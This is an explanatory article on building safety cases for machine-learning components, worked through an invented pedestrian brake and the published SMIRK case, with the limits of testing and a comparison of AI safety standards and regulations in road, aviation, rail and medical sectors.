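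The tree also shows how doubts accumulate. Suppose the top claim needs five lower claims to be true, and the engineers are 95% confident of each. In the worst case the doubts add up, so they can be only 75% confident that all five are true. A second barrier helps if it supports the top claim separately. If the radar alone can stop the car for a person in the lane, the top claim may still be true even if the claim about the detector is false.

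Engineers can support the same claim in several ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes demonstrative arguments, comparative arguments, risk-based arguments and arguments from compliance with recognised standards, among others. A comparative argument for the car might be that the new detector does no worse than the one in last year's model. This takes little effort to show, but any doubt about the old detector also applies to the new one.

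### AMLAS: six stages for one component

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring ML components, gives developers a sequence of activities and an argument template for each of its six stages (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). The last column shows how the stages apply to the invented car.

| Stage | What the team does | Pedestrian brake |
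|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | The detector must find people in the lane; the radar carries part of the burden |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into measurable performance and robustness | 99.5% of encounters at 14.4 metres, including in rain |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks three separate datasets | One set for development, one for internal tests, one for verification |
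| 4. Learning | Trains several models, selects one and records the reasons | Why the team chose this confidence threshold |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have never seen, or proves properties of it | 600 new encounters, run by other engineers |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system and monitors the assumptions | Track tests in rain; a check that the camera is not blocked |

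After a failed test, the team may have to return to any earlier stage. For example, if the detector misses people in low sun, the team may need to collect more pictures of people in that light or change the requirement.

The argument needs more than good test results, because they show little about how the developers obtained them. AMLAS therefore marks certain links in the tree as assurance claim points, where the team must add an argument about confidence. At the link to the training data, for example, the team has to argue that the data were good enough to teach the detector to meet its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also want verification to be more independent the more critical the model is. Separate data may be enough for a minor function, but for a brake the manufacturer may need separate engineers or a separate company.

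Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical about proofs that have no practical meaning. Developers can sometimes prove that a network's output for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but they point out that the user learns little from this about how the network performs in rain. The method is limited in scope because it focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they go into use.

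### How the component's case joins the system's

AMLAS assumes that the requirements it receives from the rest of the system are correct. If those requirements omit people in wheelchairs, the team can finish all six stages and produce a complete safety case for a detector that misses them. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption in the argument and leave its justification to the safety case for the whole system.

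York's companion method, SACE, covers that larger case. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *The Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* describes it as a safety process with its own argument templates for the autonomous system and its surroundings. For the invented car, the SACE case would contain the hazard analysis, the choice of radar, the behaviour after an alarm and, as one branch, the AMLAS case for the detector. York's researchers still maintain the method, and released version 1.1 in July 2026 (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*).

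Neither method replaces ordinary safety engineering. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes remain valid but need additions where a learned model is used for perception or decision-making. Others have adapted the methods to new fields. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) builds on SACE to assess autonomous trains at the concept stage, so that a company can judge whether a design is feasible before investing in it.

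### SMIRK, a published case for a pedestrian brake

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, but researchers have published a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released it with SMIRK's software and data in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022; published in the *Software Quality Journal* in 2023). They believed this was the first full application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. The detector, YOLOv5, is now an old model, but the case is still instructive because outsiders can check each step.

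The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives on a single-lane country road through open fields at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The team identified two hazards. The first is that the system misses a pedestrian, which is probably fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is what the team called ghost braking, where the system brakes for something that is not a pedestrian and the driver can do nothing to counteract it. To address both, the system requirement is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team therefore required the ML component to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and to reject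 objects that do not resemble its training data.

The system reaches its decision in five steps.

1. The radar finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is below four seconds, the software consults the camera.
2. The detector decides whether the object is a pedestrian.
3. If so, a monitor rejects the object if that part of the picture has too large a reconstruction error.
4. A set of rules rejects the physically impossible, such as a flying pedestrian.
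5. If no step has rejected the object, the car brakes at full power.

The system brakes only if every check allows it, which reduces ghost braking but means that it misses more pedestrians. If the monitor rejects a real person, the fallback is the driver, who has less than four seconds to act.

The team generated all the data in the simulator. It ran each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and used five geometric shapes as unfamiliar objects. The team trained the detector on three adult figures and a cylinder. A businesswoman, a boy, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid appeared only in the verification data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the verification.

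### What the tests found

The table compares the verification results with the four main performance requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

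The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved that problem and rejected every cube and pyramid. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with its monitor met all the requirements. However, it failed the requirement in the last row as written, which allows 1%, and passed only because they applied a limit of 3% in their results. The difference may be a leftover from an earlier draft.

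The monitor also had a drawback that the totals don't show. It raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and about 92% of the additional misses were pictures of the road worker. The detector itself had found him almost every time, so the monitor was discarding correct detections, perhaps because none of the training figures wore work clothes. Based on the published counts, the complete component missed him in between 8% and 9% of pictures within 50 metres. This doesn't violate the 7% limit, which applies to all pedestrians together, but a worst-group requirement would have exposed the problem. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately as the most difficult group and found that the component met the limits for them.

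The team then tested the whole system. Varying the figure, position, direction and speeds gave 2,430 possible scenarios with a pedestrian. The team chose 25 that together covered every pair of values. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In 13 further scenarios with geometric shapes, it never braked for the shape.

Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to stop in time. In one, a person stood 15 metres ahead when the test began, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before it hit them. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. If it had braked as hard as the first car, it should have lost about 4 m/s in the time available. So late detection can't be the whole explanation, and the brakes or the simulation deserved a closer look.

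### What SMIRK leaves unproven

Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically examined how much of its safety case would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the stages on data and deployment to change most. The simulated scenery hardly varies except for moving clouds, so the detector has been exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. A real country road would have signposts, animals and shadows. The radar results are also uncertain because the team gave every geometric shape the same simple radar signature.

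The case leaves out deliberate attacks and people who are sitting or lying on the road. It covers one driver-assistance function in isolation, whereas a real car has several that share sensors and brakes. Even so, the argument for this component required 34 documents and datasets, and a case for driving on a town street at night would probably require more.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

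Testing can support moderate claims. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented car wants to show that failures to brake happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The $3/n$ rule, with $n$ counting hours instead of encounters, requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would reach that total in about four months.

Aircraft designers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the same rule, showing this requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure such high reliability in life-critical software, even if the software has redundant versions.

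Simulation is faster, but three billion simulated hours support a claim only about the simulator. To extend that claim to the aircraft, engineers would need to know that the simulator includes everything that causes a failure even once in a billion hours, and they could not test that either.

### What prior confidence and operating experience add

Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance, and prior confidence can make a test count for more. Suppose they are 90% confident, before any test, that a braking program fails at most once in 10 million encounters. They give a 10% chance to some mistake that makes it fail once in 10,000. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence, $p_g$ and $p_b$ the good and bad failure rates, and $n$ the number of encounters without a failure. Bayes' theorem gives

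$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{no failures})=\frac{\theta(1-p_g)^n}{\theta(1-p_g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_b)^n}$$

After 30,000 encounters without a failure, confidence in the lower failure rate rises from 90% to 99.4%. The test alone would support only a failure rate below one in 10,000.

The gain depends on what the engineers think could have gone wrong. If the mistake would cause a failure only once in a million encounters, the same test raises their confidence from 90% to 90.2%, because a program with that mistake would very probably pass too. Most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a proof or a design simple enough to check completely, and a braking program can have both. Engineers usually have neither for a neural network, so 90% confidence in it before testing would be little more than an opinion.

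Operating experience provides far more hours than any test. If a million cars each drive 300 hours in the first year without a brake failure, the record supports a failure rate below one in 100 million hours. But the public is exposed to the risk while this evidence accumulates. The evidence also holds only if the manufacturer learns of every failure, including those where the pedestrian got out of the way, and if the detector is retrained, the earlier record is much weaker evidence about the new version. A cautious manufacturer can first release the function to a few thousand cars at low speed, then raise the speed limit as the record grows.

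Past experience can also give false comfort. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had failed to deal with serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years.

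### The objection from confirmation bias

The Nimrod safety case is a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Safety cases seem prone to this bias because the people who write them start from the claim that the system is safe and then collect evidence for it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among four common criticisms of safety cases. The others are that engineers get little guidance on building good arguments, that the method depends on the regulator's culture, and that it handles uncertainty poorly.

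One remedy is to record doubts in the safety case itself. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), a study of carmakers' related security cases, describes a method in which engineers give each claim a confidence level and argue separately that the evidence is good enough. Engineers can also record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and keep each one open until someone answers it. For SMIRK, a defeater such as "the monitor may reject people in unusual clothes" would have led someone to count the misses for each figure at short range. However, a team in a hurry can write weak defeaters and dismiss them easily.

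Independent review is the other main remedy, and SMIRK shows its value and its limits. Reviewers from several organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification, which led to two new robustness requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. Separate engineers verified the model. The team still concluded that every requirement was met, despite the 3% limit and the model's failures to detect the road worker. The reviewers and testers belonged to the same project, whose stated aim was to demonstrate a complete safety case.

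Anyone can find these weaknesses because the team published its results in detail. This is a strong argument for showing the raw counts to people with no stake in approval, but companies have reasons to resist. Borg and colleagues report that their project largely removed the record of who had contributed what because its industrial partners feared liability.

The objection is correct that a safety case does not protect its authors from wishful thinking, but it is less convincing as a reason to abandon safety cases, because engineers who fill in a checklist can want approval just as much. A written argument at least gives critics a specific step to attack, though this helps only if the regulator employs critics with enough time and knowledge to do so.

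### The BIG argument and general-purpose AI

More recent work from York widens the case beyond one system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means it weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. "Integrated" means it joins the social, ethical and technical parts of the case. "Grounded" means it keeps established safety practices, such as matching effort to risk and making each claim traceable to its evidence.

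For the pedestrian brake, a BIG argument would sit above the SACE and AMLAS cases and address who benefits from the function and who bears the remaining risk. A detector that misses fewer people overall but more children might pass a purely technical case that limits the average miss rate. Under the BIG argument, the manufacturer would have to justify that distribution of risk openly. The proposal provides a structure for this justification, but people can still disagree about whether it is good enough.

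Habli and colleagues intend the argument to apply to both narrow components and general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have also become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases in frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose models.

Such models fit the method less easily than a pedestrian detector does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, observe that their development can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context. SMIRK's case could list every kind of object its car would meet, because the team had put each one on the road. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to advise a hospital, so a hospital that uses the model has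 to supply much of the context, and therefore a large part of the argument.

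## What standards and regulators ask for in each sector

A manufacturer writes its own safety case, but the rules of its sector determine what the case must contain and who judges it. Governments set binding regulations, and committees of engineers write voluntary standards with the technical detail. According to the National Academies report, the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. The report's committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents.

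Many of the documents that deal specifically with learned components are young. In October 2026, several were drafts, and committees were already replacing others.

### Grading a component by its use and its technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers all industries and offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's main tool is an example grading scheme with two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes how a system relies on the AI technology. The last column applies it to the invented car.

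| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Invented car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to decide automatically | The detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to decide automatically | A learned check that reports a worn camera to the workshop |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes part of the braking software |
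| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A tool that writes the software for the worn-camera check |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned speed controller that makes emergencies more or less frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A music recommender on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the component.

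| Technology class | Meaning | What follows at levels A1 to C |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are sufficient | Engineers apply those standards |
| II | Existing standards fall short, but engineers can identify methods that fill the gap | Engineers add requirements suited to the usage level |
| III | Existing standards fall short, and no known methods fill the gap | In January 2024, nobody knew a suitable set of requirements |

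At level D, existing standards are enough for every class because the main requirement is to keep the component separate. Level D is also the only level at which a component may keep learning during use.

One component can have parts in several classes. The libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can belong to Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III. The architecture can also change the usage level. If a learned speed controller is the only thing keeping a car from hitting a wall, its usage level is A1. If a verified controller can always override it, as in the Simplex architecture, there is a good case for moving it to C.

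The scheme helps teams see where they need new methods, but it leaves them the hardest decision, which is choosing the class. Engineers who accept statistical tests and a partial specification will probably put the pedestrian detector in Class II. Those who share Salay and Czarnecki's concern about the missing specification may put it in Class III, which has no approved approach.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor series, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is needed because existing cross-industry standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for companies to adopt. The series will also consider how security threats affect safety. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, engineers will use the requirements alongside existing functional safety standards. The series was still in preparation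 in 2026, when the comment period for the committee draft of its examples closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

### Four documents for road vehicles

No single standard covers the whole pedestrian brake.

| Document | What it covers | Invented car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A programming error drops the brake command |
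| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from performance limits, without any malfunction | The detector finds the man in the dark coat too late |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI elements, for which it adapts and extends the other two | The detector's requirements, data, training and tests |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | Outside its scope, because a driver supervises the car |

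Different parts of a single component can fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the standards to a model that estimates a battery's charge, explains that conventional pre-processing stays under ISO 26262 even inside an AI system. In the pedestrian brake, the program that resizes the camera's images would therefore come under ISO 26262, and the network that receives them under ISO/PAS 8800. The battery model did not need ISO 21448 because it uses no complex sensors, but the brake does need it because it relies on a camera.

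ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), follows the engineering layers, with separate chapters on safety requirements, architecture, data and verification. The results feed an assurance argument. Hazard analysis is left to the vehicle-level standards. ISO explains that the document contains no detailed product requirements because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project team therefore has to argue its own case, and two carmakers could follow the document and settle on different miss rates.

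*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for an AI safety requirement. They include the safety requirements engineers assigned to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear during operation.

### The missing step from a risk target to a miss rate

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

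The invented brake shows what the conversion involves. Let $r$ be the tolerable number of failures to brake per hour, and $k$ the number of times per hour that a driver fails to react to a person in the lane. The brake may then fail in at most this share of encounters:

$$p\le\frac{r}{k}$$

Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one failure in 100,000 hours, and drivers need the brake once in 500 hours. The limit is then one failure in 200 encounters, which is the figure in the detector's requirement. If drivers learn to rely on the brake and need it once in 50 hours, the limit falls to one in 2,000. By the $3/n$ rule, the manufacturer then needs 6,000 encounters without a failure instead of 600. A Level 3 car must brake by itself for every person in the lane, so $k$ is much higher still.

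The criticism is fair, but no general standard could supply $k$, because it depends on the streets, the drivers and the function. A standard could, however, require manufacturers to publish how they estimated $k$. Better guidance on measurement may follow. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* records a planned international report on the subject, begun in June 2026.

ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). A series of full International Standards will replace it. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the part on general requirements, which will apply to any AI technology; later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning (ISO, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*). ISO is also preparing a new edition of ISO 26262, and its vocabulary was a working draft in March 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*).

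Unlike the three ISO documents, UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case itself. It lists topics that the case must address, including how the manufacturer will learn from incidents, but sets no acceptable miss rate and prescribes no particular technique. A driverless taxi company could use it to check whether its case covers a pedestrian trapped under the car, but would still have to decide what the car should do in that situation.

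### Aviation: assurance of the learning process

Conventional aviation software standards rely on tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance for models that engineers cannot trace in this way. Learning assurance consists of planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data.

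EASA's guidance is a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It turns the usual V-shaped sequence into a W. For a model that finds a runway in camera images, the work could run as follows.

1. Engineers define the approach angles, distances, light and weather in which the model must work, and derive requirements from them.
2. They specify and collect images that represent those conditions, and keep the test images separate.
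3. They train the model and verify it against its requirements. This is the middle of the W.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
5. They verify the converted model, then test it as part of the whole system.

The second verification matters because conversion can change the model's behaviour. Developers often round a network's parameters so that it runs faster, and the converted model may then miss a runway that the original barely detected.

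EASA's guidance covers models that assist people or work with them, and excludes advanced automation. Models must stop learning before approval. EASA expected to limit the use of learned components at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, until it had more experience. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, as with an autopilot during an automatic landing. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications.

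ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard by the European organisation EUROCAE and the American association SAE, was still a draft in 2025. It is meant to give industry a detailed development process for aviation products that contain machine learning, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. If regulators recognise it, the standard could become one accepted way of meeting the objectives in EASA's guidance.

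### Rail: a technique that needs a written excuse

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s without machine learning, because equipment on the track communicates with the train. A driverless train on an ordinary line has to read signals designed for human eyes, which is a task for machine learning.

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, grades software from Basic Integrity through safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 and rates each technique at each grade. In the edition from the Norwegian standards body, NEK (2023), machine learning in the software architecture has no rating at Basic Integrity and is "Not Recommended" at all four SILs. A company that uses it anyway must record its reasons in the quality assurance plan or a document that the plan refers to.

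The rating does not ban machine learning, but a company that uses it has to persuade the assessor to accept it. The standard lists approved combinations of techniques that an assessor must accept if the company has applied them correctly, and none of those for software architecture includes machine learning.

A draft amendment of April 2026 keeps this position. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes it as guidance that adds no technical requirements, and gives 26 June 2026 as the deadline for comments. The draft clarifies that the table applies to software running on the railway, not to development tools. It also lists four problems that no technique, existing or under development, can yet reliably solve: gathering sufficiently complete training data, verifying the trained software, checking that it has learned the right function, and protecting it from adversarial attacks.

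France's railway safety authority has considered how it might approve a train with a learned component. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, explain that the authority approves only whole vehicles or fixed installations, not individual components. Their example is a camera model that sorts what lies ahead into six categories. The train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but for smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to limit the risk from fire.

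The train still brakes if the model misclassifies a person as a rock, but it speeds up towards the person if the model misclassifies them as smoke. A single accuracy figure over all six categories would weight both errors equally, so the safety case needs separate figures for detecting an obstacle and for recognising smoke.

Boucault and colleagues derive four requirements:

- The company must demonstrate the model's accuracy for a stated area of use.
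- It must monitor whether the accuracy lasts.
- Investigators must be able to reproduce the model's behaviour after an accident.
- Staff who work with the output need the skills and tools to question it.

To reproduce an accident, investigators need a copy of the model as it was at the time and a recording of its input. This requirement is useful in any sector, because investigators cannot test an explanation on a model that has changed since the accident. The paper leaves several questions open, including how much testing is enough. Testing alone cannot settle that question for a SIL 4 function, whose dangerous failures must typically occur less than once in 100 million hours.

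### Medical devices: design records and retraining

Medical device regulators often build on two international standards named in the National Academies report, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software. IEC 62304 puts software in Class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury. The manufacturer must then document a detailed design for each software unit, precise enough for a programmer to implement it correctly.

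A manufacturer can write a detailed design for the program that runs a sepsis model, but hardly for the learned dosing rule inside it. Someone has to decide whether records of the data and training can replace that design. The standard was first published in 2006, before this question arose.

Many medical models avoid part of the problem because they only advise a clinician, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies report notes that many safety-critical systems, by contrast, must be safe without human intervention. The difference matters most when the clinician is too busy to check the advice.

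A retrained model may need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then update the model within the plan's limits without a new application. For the sepsis model, such a plan might allow retraining on data from more hospitals, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one in any listed group of patients.

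### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors and imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components of certain regulated products. Three of its articles correspond closely to the engineering layers.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design where technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform the users. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it defined beforehand, and consider whether the system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

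Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. Doing so could have exposed the fault in the US health-care algorithm, whose developers assumed that patients' costs measured their needs.

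Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, so it also addresses the system's architecture. Where appropriate, security measures must cover adversarial inputs and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Providers must declare the model's accuracy, but the article sets no numerical limits, so harmonised standards or the provider's own risk analysis must determine what is appropriate.

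An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and safety components in the supply of water or electricity. They apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The three articles do not apply directly to the invented car on either date. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own sector laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The articles do apply directly to medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Developers of a sepsis model could therefore have an explicit legal duty to examine their data for bias years before developers of a pedestrian detector do.

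### How the sectors compare

| Sector | Testing for bias | Deliberate attacks | Learned component at the highest integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 points to separate guidance on bias | Mainly the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434 | No general ban; the manufacturer has to make the case |
| Aviation | EASA's guidance includes unfair bias in an ethics assessment | A security assessment alongside the safety assessment | EASA expected to restrict levels A and B |
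| Rail | No bias test among the main techniques in EN 50716 | A separate security specification; the draft amendment also lists attacks as an unsolved problem | Not recommended at any SIL, but possible with written reasons |
| Medical devices in the EU | Article 10 requires an examination of the data | Security standards for health software, and Article 15 | No general ban; Class C requires a detailed design of each unit |

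The strongest duty on bias concerns the data, but a detector trained on balanced data can still miss more children than adults. The AI Act's rules on technical documentation come closer to testing the result. They require the provider to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used, but they don't set a minimum accuracy that every group must meet.

Keeping attacks in a separate security standard is practical because analysing an attacker's skills and equipment is specialist work. But findings may not pass between the security and safety teams. The security team may find that a printed shirt hides a pedestrian and rate the attack as unlikely, while the safety team continues to use a miss rate measured on ordinary clothes. The rail draft gives a reason to discuss attacks in the software safety standard too. It links them to missing causality, meaning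 that the model relies on patterns that do not define the object, and such a model may also fail when nobody is attacking it.

The sectors disagree most openly about the highest integrity level. A blanket warning like the one in EN 50716 is easy to apply and protects against overconfident developers. But it is equally severe at SIL 1 and SIL 4, although a company needs far more evidence at SIL 4. The road vehicle approach is more flexible but depends more on the quality of the argument and its reviewers.

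In practice, both approaches encourage a similar design. A train builder can avoid justifying machine learning at SIL 4 by giving the safety function to conventional equipment and keeping the learned component at Basic Integrity, just as the pedestrian brake design assigns level C to the radar. Both designs need conventional equipment that can protect people without the learned component. A train that has to read a trackside signal may have no such equipment, because radar cannot distinguish red from green.
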